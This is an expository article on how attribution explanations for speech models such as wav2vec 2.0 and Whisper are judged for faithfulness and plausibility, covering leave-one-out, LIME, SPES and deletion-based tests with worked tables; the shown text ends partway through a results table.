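# Faithfulness and plausibility as tests of explanations for speech models

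## How speech models work and how their outputs are explained

Speech models are neural networks that turn recorded speech into a transcript, a translation, a guess at the speaker's emotion, or the request behind a spoken command. These networks store what they have learned in millions or billions of numerical weights, and reading them does not show why a given recording led to a given output. Researchers have therefore developed methods that explain individual outputs, most often by scoring how much each part of the recording mattered.

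These explanations are judged on faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on to produce its output. Plausibility is how reasonable and convincing the explanation seems to people. Both are hard to assess for speech because the signal is continuous and redundant, and carries meaning in tone as well as words.

### From sound to model input

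A digital recording is a long list of numbers, called the waveform, that tracks sound pressure from moment to moment. Most speech models take 16,000 of these numbers, or samples, per second, so a three-second command has 48,000 samples, each of which means little on its own. A spectrogram represents the same signal more compactly. Software slides a short window along the waveform and measures the energy in each frequency band, which produces a grid of time against frequency. Some models instead use learned frames, which their first layers create by converting each short stretch of the waveform into a list of numbers. Training determines what those numbers capture.

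*wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced a model of the same name, developed at Facebook AI, that works from the raw waveform. Seven layers of filters produce one frame about every 20 milliseconds, each computed from 25 milliseconds of audio (400 samples). The frames then pass through a Transformer, a network in which every position in a sequence can draw on every other, so each output frame carries information from the whole recording. Training starts with unlabelled speech. The system hides about half of the frames, and the model has to pick the right content for each gap from a set that also includes decoys. Engineers then add an output layer and train the model further on labelled examples for a particular task.

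OpenAI's Whisper takes as input a spectrogram, a grid of 80 frequency bands measured over 25-millisecond windows that advance 10 milliseconds at a time (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). An encoder turns 30 seconds of this into frames, and a decoder writes out the text piece by piece. OpenAI trained the model on 680,000 hours of audio with matching transcripts from the internet.

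An audio language model is a large language model that takes audio as input and answers in text. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Sound Go?*, describe its usual parts: an audio encoder, often Whisper's; a projector that converts the encoder's frames into the format the language model uses for text; and the language model itself. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes a typical model, whose Whisper-derived encoder delivers 25 frames a second through a small two-layer adapter. Other developers train their own encoders. The encoder in the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) was trained on 40 million hours of labelled data and delivers only 6.25 frames a second, or one for every 160 milliseconds of sound. At that rate, a short word such as "up" may span little more than one frame, which limits how finely anyone could assign credit to parts of the audio. Jo and colleagues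 also note that these models still often follow the words and underuse the tone.

### Turning a command into an intent

Spoken language understanding (SLU) covers the tasks that draw meaning from speech. A common one is intent classification, which identifies what the speaker wants. In a conventional system, a speech recogniser produces a transcript and a second program works out the intent from the text. *Speech Model Pre-training for End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding* (Lugosch, Ravanelli and colleagues, 2019) describes the alternative, an end-to-end model that maps audio directly to the intent. This model avoids the error-prone transcript and can use cues that a transcript lacks, such as the rhythm and melody of the voice. But without a transcript to inspect, whatever the model relied on has to be found in the audio.

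Lugosch and colleagues also released Fluent Speech Commands, a dataset of 30,043 recordings in which 97 speakers read out commands for a smart home or virtual assistant. The commands come in 248 phrasings and express 31 intents. Each intent combines an action, an object and a location, so the correct labels for "Turn up the bedroom heat" are *increase*, *heat* and *bedroom*. For each label, a model built with Lugosch and colleagues' approach assigns a probability to each option on a short list. The options for location are *kitchen*, *bedroom*, *washroom* and *none*.

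A speech model can be highly accurate on familiar commands without handling words as people do. Lugosch and colleagues report that a model trained on commands with "bedroom" and "washroom" will take "bathroom" to mean the bedroom, because "bathroom" sounds more like "bedroom" than like "washroom". The model had learned to match sounds to labels, and its accuracy on familiar commands would not have revealed this.

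### Attribution by gradients and by masking

An attribution is an explanation that scores each part of the input for its contribution to the output. The two main families of attribution methods are gradient methods and masking methods. Gradient methods use the network's internal calculations to work out how sensitive the output is to each input value. Masking methods replace parts of the input with silence, noise or a neutral value and measure how the output changes, without looking inside the network.

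The simplest gradient method is Saliency, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman proposed for images in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). It computes the slope of the class score with respect to each input value, meaning how much the score would move if that value changed very slightly. The method is very fast because one backward pass through the network gives the slopes for every input value.

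Slopes can mislead, however. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of an output that rises in step with an input until the input reaches 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero and the input gets no credit, even though moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the input x with a neutral baseline x′ and adds up the slopes along the straight line between the two:

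IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i] dα

Here F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the change in the output. More generally, the scores for all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′). Silence is the obvious baseline for speech, and Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) used it in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*.

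A gradient method applied to a waveform assigns a score to every sample, producing tens of thousands of scores for a few seconds of speech. Researchers can add or average these over longer stretches afterwards. With masking, they choose the size of the pieces beforehand, and smaller pieces require more computation because each masked copy needs its own run through the model. Masking a three-second command one 10-millisecond slice at a time takes 300 runs, and Shen and colleagues found that 10 milliseconds was the finest division their computing resources allowed. Masking one word at a time takes one run per word.

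Masking also began with pictures, when Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered portions of an image to see which of them a classifier depended on. Leave-one-out is the plainest version. It masks one part, runs the model again, restores the part and moves on to the next. The score of part x_i for class k is

r(x_i) = f(y=k | x) − f(y=k | x without x_i)

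where f(y=k | x) is the probability that the model gives to class k for the full input x. A positive score means that the part supported the class. A negative score means that the class became more probable once the part was gone.

Leave-one-out masks only one part at a time, so it can misjudge parts whose effects depend on each other. If a command states the room twice, silencing either mention barely changes the prediction because the other is still there. Both mentions then score near zero, even though the prediction depends entirely on having at least one of them. If the model instead needs two words together, removing either one ruins the prediction, so each gets full credit.

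LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, masks several parts at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for any classifier, and on a spoken command it could work like this:

1. Write the command as a row of ones and zeros, one per word, where 1 means audible and 0 means masked. The full "Turn up the bedroom heat" is 1 1 1 1 1, and 1 0 1 1 0 is the copy without "up" and "heat".
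2. Generate many such copies at random, run each through the model, and note the probability of the class in question.
3. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a linear model, g, that predicts the probability by adding up one number for each audible word. The fit minimises the sum over all copies of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where f(z) is the speech model's probability for copy z and π(z) is the weight of that copy.

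Each word's score is the number the linear model attaches to it. In effect, LIME replaces a complicated model with a simple sum that behaves similarly for inputs close to this one. Ribeiro and colleagues note that if the model's behaviour is far from a simple sum even for these nearby inputs, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They also note that the choice of parts matters. For example, the presence or absence of patches of a picture cannot explain why a classifier calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", since the tint is everywhere. Any method that scores words has the same difficulty with a speech model that responds to a speaker's overall tone of voice.

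### Scoring the words of a spoken command

Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*, brought both masking methods to SLU, using words as the unit. Their main argument is that word-level explanations are easier to understand, since spectrogram heatmaps are hard for non-specialists to interpret and single speech sounds are too fine a unit for a task such as identifying a speaker's intent.

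The method first has to find the words in the audio. It does this by forced alignment, which automatically matches a transcript to the audio and gives each word or phoneme a start and end time. (A phoneme is the smallest unit of sound that distinguishes one word from another, such as the "p" in "tap".) Pastor and colleagues used WhisperX (Bain, Huh and colleagues, 2023), which detects where there is speech, transcribes it with Whisper, and runs a separate phoneme recogniser over the same audio. An algorithm then finds the best path through the transcript's phonemes, in order, and each word runs from the start of its first phoneme to the end of its last.

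The alignment is good but not exact. On recorded meetings, 84.1% of the words that WhisperX output were correct and within 200 milliseconds of the right place, a tolerance long enough to contain a short word. It found 60.3% of the words spoken. For telephone calls, the figures were 93.2% and 65.4%. Read commands are much easier to transcribe. Pastor and colleagues measured a word error rate of only 1.72% on Fluent Speech Commands, against 15.77% on IEMOCAP, a set of acted conversations for emotion recognition. A wrong word in the transcript does limited harm, since the method still silences a stretch of real audio and only the label is wrong. A misplaced boundary is worse because it attributes the sound of one word to its neighbour.

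Once it has the times, the method silences word segments by setting their samples to zero. Pastor and colleagues preferred this to cutting the segments out because cutting would have shortened the recording, which might itself have changed the prediction. With leave-one-out, the method silences each word in turn and calculates the change in probability with the formula above. With LIME, it makes 1,000 copies with random words silenced and fits the linear model to the results. A five-word command allows only 32 combinations of silent and audible words, so many of the copies are repeats. A twenty-word sentence allows over a million, so the scores can depend on which combinations are drawn.

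Pastor and colleagues give no score to pauses or the ends of recordings, which they assume carry no semantic information and do not affect the classification. That assumption seems safe enough for a command about heating, but it is riskier for emotion recognition, where a hesitation or a sigh between words could reveal the speaker's emotion.

For "Turn up the bedroom heat", a wav2vec 2.0 model got all three labels right, and Pastor and colleagues give these scores:

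| Word | Score for *increase* (action) | Score for *heat* (object) | Score for *bedroom* (location) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Turn" | 0.250 | 0 | 0.002 |
| "up" | 0.545 | 0 | 0.006 |
| "the" | 0.260 | 0 | 0.087 |
| "bedroom" | 0.139 | 0.014 | 0.997 |
| "heat" | 0.021 | 0.550 | 0.323 |

They do not state which of the two methods produced the table. It was almost certainly leave-one-out, because the preprint that Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2023) posted under the same title contains identical numbers and had no other word-level method. If so, each entry is a difference in probability. Silencing "up" lowers the probability of *increase* by 0.545, while silencing "heat" lowers it by only 0.021. In the last column, the 0.997 for "bedroom" means that the model gave the location a probability near 1 with the word and near 0 without it.

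The highest score in every column falls on the word that a person would pick, and Pastor and colleagues call the result reasonable and in line with their expectations. The smaller scores are less intuitive. For *increase*, "the" scores slightly more than "Turn". The boundary may have fallen a little early, so that the segment for "the" contains the end of "up", or the model may really use the sound of "up the" as a unit; the table does not show which. "Heat" also contributes 0.323 to *bedroom*, which no listener would expect. The scores for *increase* add up to 1.215, although a probability can fall by at most 1. Leave-one-out scores, unlike those of Integrated Gradients, do not divide up a fixed total, so 0.545 does not mean that "up" is responsible for 54.5% of the decision. A sum this high indicates that the model uses some of the words in combination.

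The same scores can describe a model's behavior across a whole dataset. Pastor and colleagues averaged them for each word over the Fluent Speech Commands test set and found mostly sensible pairings, such as "cooler" with *decrease* and "newspaper" with *bring*. However, "pause" supported not only *deactivate*, as it should, but also *decrease*, which they regard as an error in the model. The software library ferret includes the method, and the example in its *Speech XAI* documentation applies leave-one-out to a wav2vec 2.0 intent model.

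Word scores cover only part of what a speech model can respond to. Pastor and colleagues concede that word scores may help little with tasks such as identifying the speaker or the language, so they added separate scores for pitch, speaking rate, noise and reverberation.

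## What faithfulness and plausibility mean, and how they differ

Pastor and colleagues first published the scores for "Turn up the bedroom heat" in their 2023 preprint. They called the explanation plausible and added that one could therefore "trust the model for this prediction". The 2024 version drops the remark about trust. The inference from plausibility to trust was weak, because scores can match what a person expects whether or not the model worked that way.

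Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, set out the distinction that later work on text and speech has mostly kept. They define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's "true reasoning process". Neither idea was new, and they trace this use of "faithful" to a 1985 paper by Harrington and colleagues. Jacovi and Goldberg complained that researchers often confused the two or never said which one they were measuring. They found that faithfulness was also called fidelity, accountability, trustworthiness and descriptive accuracy, among other names. They thought this confusion was dangerous because a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, will assume that the explanation shows how the model reached the prediction. If it doesn't,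 the judge may base a legal decision on a false account.

"Reasoning process" is a loose term for what happens inside a neural network, and Jacovi and Goldberg themselves ask what it could mean and how anyone could compare two such processes. For an attribution, it is enough to ask whether the model relied on the parts of the recording that received high scores.

### Four combinations

An explanation can meet both criteria, only one, or neither. The score of 0.997 for "bedroom" in the command example meets both, because the prediction collapsed without that word and any listener would also have picked it.

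An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, *A Finetuned SpeechLLM for Joint Multi-Granular L2 Assessment and Natural-Language Rationales* (2026) describes a system that grades language learners' speech and writes a reason for its grades. The reasons agree strongly with the model's own grades for whole sentences, but only weakly for single words and phonemes. One reason reads "The word TROOPS has a slight error in the second letter". A learner might well accept that, but it refers to spelling, and the model was supposed to be grading sound.

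An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Suppose the angry speakers in a training set were recorded in a room with a humming fan, and an emotion model learned to recognise the hum. A faithful explanation would give its highest scores to the pauses, where the hum is clearest. Most people would dismiss this as a malfunction, but it would be the most valuable explanation of the four because it would reveal a fault nobody would have guessed.

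Gatto's master's thesis, *Explainable AI for Speech Data*, supervised by two of Pastor's team, includes an explanation that is neither faithful nor plausible. It explains a French intent model's response to "J'aime les chansons de Jacques Brel" ("I like Jacques Brel's songs") and gives the highest score to "J'" ("I"). It is hard to see why "I" should reveal that someone is talking about music they like. Gatto listened to the masked audio and found that the silence had also cut into "aime" ("like"). The model had lost part of the word that mattered, so it was wrong to attribute the score to "J'" alone.

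The two criteria can also conflict when measured. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, compared several kinds of highlighting for text models. Highlighting that linked whole phrases did best on most measures, but its agreement with human highlights traded off against its comprehensiveness, which is how far the model's confidence falls when the highlighted parts are removed.

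### Why human judgement stays out of faithfulness tests

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that nobody can tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. A person who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can supply correct explanations to compare against. Asking people to rate explanations therefore measures plausibility, even if they are asked to rate faithfulness.

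They also rule out comparing explanations with answers that people marked in advance. Annotators who mark the important words in a command record what a model *should* use. A model that gets the command wrong, or gets it right in an unusual way, may have used something else, in which case a faithful explanation would score badly.

Jacovi and Goldberg's final criticism concerns user performance as a test. Researchers often judge an explanation by whether it helps people decide when to accept a model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. A spoken version could highlight words like "kitchen" after correct predictions and words like "of" after wrong ones. Users would soon learn to accept predictions with sensible-looking highlights and reject the rest, which would improve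 their decisions even though the highlights were random. The system is useful because the plausibility of its highlights happens to track the model's accuracy, but the highlights don't show what the model relied on.

People still have to design and run the tests. The argument also doesn't cover researchers who train a model to depend on a cue they planted. They know what the model relies on and can check an explanation against that, but few people who need an explanation have this knowledge.

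### An explainer that never consults the model

A program could produce convincing explanations without running the speech model or using the audio. Given only the transcript of a command and the model's predicted label, it would highlight the word closest in meaning to the label. For "Turn up the bedroom heat", it would pick "up" for *increase*, "heat" for *heat* and "bedroom" for *bedroom*. These are the top three words in the score table, and a panel of listeners would be as satisfied with this program as with the real method. If the model wrongly predicted *bedroom* from the word "bathroom", the program would highlight "bathroom", which would also look convincing.

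The program makes a good test case for the assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind existing faithfulness tests:

- **The model assumption.** Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method therefore fails if it explains two such models differently.
- **The prediction assumption.** A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method fails if it gives different explanations for nearly identical inputs and outputs.
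- **The linearity assumption.** Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent. Researchers can then remove the parts with the highest scores and see whether the output changes.

Jacovi and Goldberg report these assumptions without endorsing them, and speech gives reasons to doubt them. Two models could both label a recording as angry, one based on the words and the other on the voice. Parts of a recording also don't contribute independently to a prediction when a speaker names the room twice. The prediction assumption is easier to test on speech than on text, though, because we can alter a recording inaudibly, while replacing even one word is a big change.

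The label-matching program passes the first two tests. Models that make the same predictions get the same highlights, and so do similar recordings with the same label. Removing the highlighted word is a better test, but the program would often pass it too, because a working intent model usually does rely on "bedroom" to predict *bedroom*. In those cases the explanation is accurate by luck. The program fails this test only when the model relies on something unexpected, which is when people most need an explanation.

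Another check is to replace the model's learned weights with random numbers and request a new explanation of the same label. The label-matching program's answer would not change. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites work by Adebayo and colleagues showing that methods whose explanations stay the same after this replacement explain nothing about the model, and concludes that a check has to be able to refute an explanation. Listeners' approval cannot refute the label-matching program's explanations, because the program only produces explanations that listeners will approve of.

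### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Researchers had mostly used these assumptions to show that a method was *not* faithful, by finding one case where it failed. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this unproductive. An explanation is simpler than the model it describes, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. A pass-or-fail standard would therefore reject every method. They proposed asking instead how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. For example, word scores might be faithful enough for household commands but not for emotion recognition, or for short commands but not for long ones. They left defining "enough" as a challenge to the field.

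Six years later, the field still has no common scale for measuring faithfulness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examined eight measures and showed that some of the best known can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They attribute this to ambiguity in the explanations. An explanation must make a definite claim before its accuracy can be judged, and highlighting a word does not make one. It may mean that the prediction *depends* on the word, or that the word is *enough* for the prediction. If a speaker says "bedroom" twice, one mention is enough for the location label, but the label does not depend on it. An explanation that highlights one mention is therefore right if highlighting means "enough" and wrong if it means "depends". In their view, the choice of measure depends on how people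 will interpret the explanation and what they will use it for.

### The objection to pursuing plausibility

In a follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue against rewarding explanations for being convincing as well as faithful. People give explanations for several purposes, such as teaching, assigning blame or persuading. Someone who asks why a model made a decision wants to understand it, not to be persuaded that it was correct. A system built to be plausible is built to persuade, so it conflicts with the user's goal. This conflict matters most when the model is wrong, and they compare it in that case to the difference between an innocent mistake and an intentional lie. They conclude that "modeling and pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is an ethical issue".

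One example is a film review that mentions Iran and says that the writer was "disappointed" the film was so short. A model has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews and to highlight the words that human annotators would highlight. Annotators avoid giving a country's name as a reason, so the model bases its decision on "Iran" but highlights "disappointed". A speech model could similarly rate callers as angry because of their accent while highlighting the word "unacceptable", and a supervisor who reviewed the call would see nothing wrong.

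The argument is strongest against systems that learn to imitate human explanations. Leave-one-out does not learn to imitate them, but researchers will still favour plausibility if they keep the methods whose results look sensible. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, see the same danger in language models that explain their own answers, where the demand for friendly interfaces may make explanations more plausible but less faithful. They are less categorical than Jacovi and Goldberg and hold that the priority should depend on the application. In a tool that helps doctors with diagnosis, for example, an unfaithful explanation could lead to the wrong treatment.

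Jacovi and Goldberg do not think that faithfulness is sufficient either. They call the requirement "vague and incomplete", and support this with an experiment on two-part text classifiers. The first part selects words, and the second makes a prediction from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the selected words, or highlight, as a faithful explanation because the second part receives nothing else. However, the first part could make the decision itself and pass it on through the positions of the words it selects. Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier on the positions only. On news articles with four possible topics, it matched the systems' decisions 35% to 42% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The definition of faithfulness does not rule out such a code, though the result does not prove that the systems used one. Jacovi and Goldberg propose requiring that a highlight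 mean to the user what it means in the system. This requirement concerns understanding, so an explanation can meet it even if the user finds the explanation unconvincing.

### Accuracy, compactness, reliability and usefulness

Accuracy is a property of the model, not of the explanation, so an explanation of a wrong prediction can still be faithful. High accuracy also does not show that a model uses sensible cues. *Using Speech Synthesis to Train End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding Models* (2019) notes that the 248 sentences in Fluent Speech Commands occur in both the training and the test recordings, so a model can do well by learning any sound that distinguishes those sentences. To address this, *Rethinking End-to-End Evaluation of Decomposable Tasks* (2021) introduced new splits of the data in which the training and test sets share as few word sequences as possible.

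A short explanation is easy to understand, which tends to make it plausible, but it may leave out much of what the model used. The scores for *increase* were spread over "up", "the", "Turn" and even "bedroom", so highlighting only "up" would be simpler but less faithful.

Reliability is whether a method gives the same explanation when applied again under similar conditions. A method that gives a different explanation each time can hardly be faithful every time, but consistency is only weak evidence of faithfulness, since the label-matching program is perfectly consistent without being faithful.

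The fictional highlighter was useful but unfaithful. An explanation can also be faithful without being useful. Sun tested whether highlights show that a language model has used a document supplied with a question, and found that highly faithful highlights were not necessarily good indicators of this.

### The score for "the"

The most surprising score in the command example is the 0.260 that "the" receives for *increase*. The score is implausible because "the" has nothing to do with increasing anything. But that is a judgement about English. The explanation may be bad, or the model may really have learned to associate "the" with *increase*.

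In one sense a leave-one-out score cannot be unfaithful, since it only records a measured fall in probability. But the conclusion that the model relies on the word "the" may be wrong, because the fall could instead be caused by a misplaced word boundary or by the sudden silence, which would be rare in training.

Gatto explained the same recording phoneme by phoneme, using a different aligner, and also silenced the phonemes in pairs. "Up" and "the" have two phonemes each, so a pair covers the whole word. Each score below is a drop in probability.

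| Silenced audio | *increase* | *bedroom* |
|---|---|---|
| "up", as a word segment | 0.545 | 0.006 |
| "up", as a pair of phonemes | 0.271 | 0.024 |
| "the", as a word segment | 0.260 | 0.087 |
| "the", as a pair of phonemes | 0.001 | 0.626 |
| "the", vowel only | 0.001 | 0.738 |

The second aligner resolves this puzzle but creates a larger one. "The" now contributes almost nothing to *increase* (0.001), as one would hope, but a great deal to *bedroom* (0.626). Someone judging plausibility would accept the first score and reject the second, even though both come from the same masked copy of the recording and any error in the boundaries would apply to both.

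Gatto offers three possible reasons for the high location score. The aligner may have misplaced the vowel of "the", so that it includes the start of "bedroom". The two words may blend in natural speech, as when the lips begin to close for the "b" before "the" ends. Or the model may use cues that people do not. After listening to the masked copies, Gatto judged the vowel correctly placed, while the "th" before it and the "b" after it were among the least accurately placed sounds. LIME also gave the vowel the second-highest score for *bedroom*, but it used the same boundaries, so the agreement does not rule out a boundary error.

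Gatto's result makes it less likely that the model depends on "the" to recognise *increase*, but it doesn't settle what went wrong with the original score of 0.260. If the first aligner had only mislabelled the end of "up" as part of "the", correcting the boundary should have raised the score for "up", but the score halved. Better evidence would come from moving the boundaries a few milliseconds at a time, replacing the silence with noise, and repeating the measurement on other speakers' recordings of the command. None of these tests requires asking anyone whether the score makes sense. If removing the sound of "the" still caused the drop in all of them, the odd score would come from the model.

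### How the choice of unit affects both criteria

The scores for "the" changed when Gatto changed the pieces being silenced. This is a general problem for speech, because a recording can be divided into samples, frames, phonemes or words, whereas text comes already divided into words. Fucci, Savoldi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainability for Speech Models* that the choice affects both faithfulness and plausibility, which they call accuracy and meaningfulness. Finer units can reflect the model's behaviour more closely, since models process speech in samples and short frames. But scoring every sample can produce 16,000 scores per second, which hardly anyone can interpret. Frames are little better unless the reader knows how to match them to speech sounds. People with some training can recognise phonemes, and everyone can recognise words.

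Words therefore start with an advantage in plausibility. In a five-word command, an explainer that picked a word at random would pick the expected one a fifth of the time, while one that picked at random from 48,000 audio samples would give listeners nothing to recognise. If people rate word scores above frame scores, they may be responding to the units rather than to the methods that produced the scores.

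Word scores can also suggest more than the evidence supports. A reader who sees a score of 0.997 for "bedroom" will probably conclude that the model recognised the word. But Gatto found that silencing only its first vowel lowered the probability by 0.968, so the model may rely mainly on that vowel. The word score, though correct, would not reveal this. Word scores also divide the recording only by time, so they cannot show which frequencies mattered. For example, Fucci and colleagues cite work on spectrograms in which a model that classified speakers' gender relied on the lower frequencies, where pitch lies.

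Fucci and colleagues recommend computing scores for the smallest units first and then grouping them into phonemes or words, so that human categories do not bias the explanation. This suits methods such as Integrated Gradients, whose scores add up to a fixed total, but not leave-one-out. In Gatto's results, silencing any single phoneme of "heat" left the probability of the object *heat* unchanged to three decimal places, so the phoneme scores add up to zero for the whole word. Silencing the first two phonemes together lowered the probability by 0.666, so the model could recover from the loss of one sound but not of both. With masking, the choice of unit therefore determines whether the scores measure how well the model copes without a sound or without a word.

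## Testing faithfulness by removing parts of the audio

If a model relied on a word to classify a command, removing that word from the recording should make the model less confident. Most faithfulness tests for speech build on this idea. Researchers remove the audio that an explanation ranks as most important and measure how far the output changes.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two standard measures come from research on text. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined them for a benchmark of seven text datasets:

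comprehensiveness = f(y=k | x) − f(y=k | x without r)

sufficiency = f(y=k | x) − f(y=k | r alone)

Here x is the full input, k is the class the model predicted, and r is the set of parts that the explanation ranks highest. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the probability of k when r is masked, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when everything except r is masked, so lower is better. These measures match the two readings of a highlight that Shanklin and colleagues distinguished. Comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depends on the highlighted parts, and sufficiency tests whether those parts are enough to produce it. A negative value means the model became more confident in k after losing part of the input.

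Most attribution methods score every word, so the evaluator has to decide how many count as "highest". DeYoung and colleagues suggested either using the number of words that people typically mark as evidence, or repeating the test at several cut-offs (the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%) and averaging the results.

In an invented example, a model gives the intent of a command a probability of 0.95, and a researcher tests the top one and top two words of an explanation:

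| Change to the recording | Probability | Fall from 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Mask the top word | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Mask the top two words | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Keep only the top word | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Keep only the top two words | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Comprehensiveness is (0.55 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.625, and sufficiency is (0.35 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.20. The explanation does well on both measures. The top two words were nearly enough by themselves, while the top word alone fell further short.

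Comprehensiveness scores are comparable only if researchers averaged them in the same way. The formula in DeYoung and colleagues also counts a step at which nothing has been removed. The probability doesn't fall at that step, so comprehensiveness in the example would be (0 + 0.55 + 0.70) / 3 = 0.417. The model's confidence affects the score too, because a probability can't fall by more than its starting value, such as 0.40. A model with low confidence will therefore get low comprehensiveness scores even if its explanations are perfect.

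DeYoung and colleagues said that how to measure faithfulness was an open question, and they did not claim that their measures were the best. Sun still used both measures for text models in 2026, masking the same number of tokens for every kind of explanation because removing more of the input usually does more damage.

### Scores for commands and emotions

Pastor and colleagues applied the two measures to speech by masking the audio segments of words instead of written words. They used the test commands from Fluent Speech Commands, one session of the acted conversations in IEMOCAP, and ITALIC, a dataset of Italian commands with 60 possible intents. For comparison, a random explainer gave each word a random score between −1 and 1. The random explainer's figures below are averages over five runs.

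| Label | Compr., leave-one-out | Compr., LIME | Compr., random | Suff., leave-one-out | Suff., LIME | Suff., random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent Speech Commands: action | 0.623 | 0.638 | 0.299 | 0.161 | 0.165 | 0.483 |
| Fluent Speech Commands: object | 0.627 | 0.663 | 0.251 | 0.086 | 0.077 | 0.447 |
| Fluent Speech Commands: location | 0.467 | 0.481 | 0.192 | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.338 |
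| ITALIC: intent | 0.693 | 0.723 | 0.325 | 0.158 | 0.139 | 0.558 |
| IEMOCAP: emotion | 0.507 | 0.484 | 0.274 | 0.310 | 0.264 | 0.454 |

Both methods beat the random explainer on every label, by far more than the variation between random runs, which was at most 0.007. On ITALIC, masking the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the probability by 0.723 on average, compared with 0.325 for random words. Pastor and colleagues conclude that their explanations are faithful and that LIME's are generally more faithful. LIME scores better than leave-one-out in eight of the ten comparisons, but never by more than 0.046.

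Location has the lowest comprehensiveness of the three labels in Fluent Speech Commands, which may be at least partly because many commands name no room. The correct label for those commands is *none*. No single word supports *none*, so silencing words may leave its probability high even when the explanation is good.

The results for emotion are weaker, especially for sufficiency. LIME beats random scores by 0.190 for emotion, against 0.419 for Italian intents, and leave-one-out beats them by only 0.144 for emotion. Keeping the top-ranked words preserved much less of an emotion prediction than of an intent prediction. One example from IEMOCAP suggests why. An actor says "It's really romantic" while laughing, and the model gives *happy* a probability of 0.95. LIME's scores for the three words are −0.02, 0.24 and 0.04. If LIME's linear model is right, silencing all three would lower the probability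 by only 0.26. The rest of the evidence must be in something the word scores do not cover, perhaps the laughter between the words. Abrupt silences may also make the speaker sound less happy. The sufficiency score cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

### Deleting patches of a spectrogram

A speech recogniser or translator produces a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it chooses each one using both the audio and the tokens it has already written. Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2024), in *SPES*, introduced an attribution method for such models. SPES, short for Spectrogram Perturbation for Explainable Speech-to-text Generation, explains every token separately:

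1. A clustering algorithm divides the spectrogram into small patches of neighbouring cells with similar energy, so that the patches follow the shapes of speech sounds. It does this at three levels of detail, with 400, 500 and 600 patches per second. For long recordings, a cap limits the total.
2. The method makes 20,000 copies of the spectrogram and masks a random half or so of the patches in each. It sets them to the average energy of the recording, which is zero after the usual normalisation.
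3. For each copy, the model again predicts the token in question. The method compares the new probabilities with the original ones for every token in the vocabulary, using a measure called KL divergence: r = Σ P(v) × log(P(v) / Q(v)). P(v) is the original probability of token v, and Q(v) is its probability after masking.
4. The score of each cell is the average r over all the copies in which that cell was masked.

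SPES scores the tokens the model has already written in the same way, by blanking them out at random in 2,000 further trials. This shows whether the model based a new token mainly on the sound or on the earlier text.

When Fucci and colleagues replaced KL divergence, which they computed over the whole vocabulary, with the change in the probability of the chosen token alone, the explanations did worse on their faithfulness test. But because KL divergence is never negative, a SPES score shows only that masking a region changed the prediction, while a leave-one-out score shows whether a word supported or opposed a class.

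Fucci and colleagues measured faithfulness with a deletion test. They averaged the token scores into one map per sentence, masked the highest-ranked 5% of the spectrogram, then the next 5%, and so on, and ran the model on the whole test set at each step. Earlier researchers had masked the region for one word and checked that the other words remained in the output. That does not work well for models that use their earlier output to predict what comes next, because one wrong word early in a sentence can lead to others.

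The result is the area under a curve of performance against the amount of audio removed. The better direction depends on how one measures performance:

- **Speech recognition** uses word error rate, which rises as transcripts get worse. A faithful explanation makes it rise quickly, so a *high* area is better.
- **Speech translation** uses BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation and falls as translations get worse. A faithful explanation makes it fall quickly, so a *low* area is better.

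They also measured size, meaning how compact an explanation is, where lower values are better. They calculated the share of cells with scores above a threshold as the threshold rose from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, then took the area under the resulting curve.

| Task | Measure | SPES | Single-cell masking | Bubble Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English recognition | Deletion (higher is better) | 92.54 | 71.39 | 65.02 |
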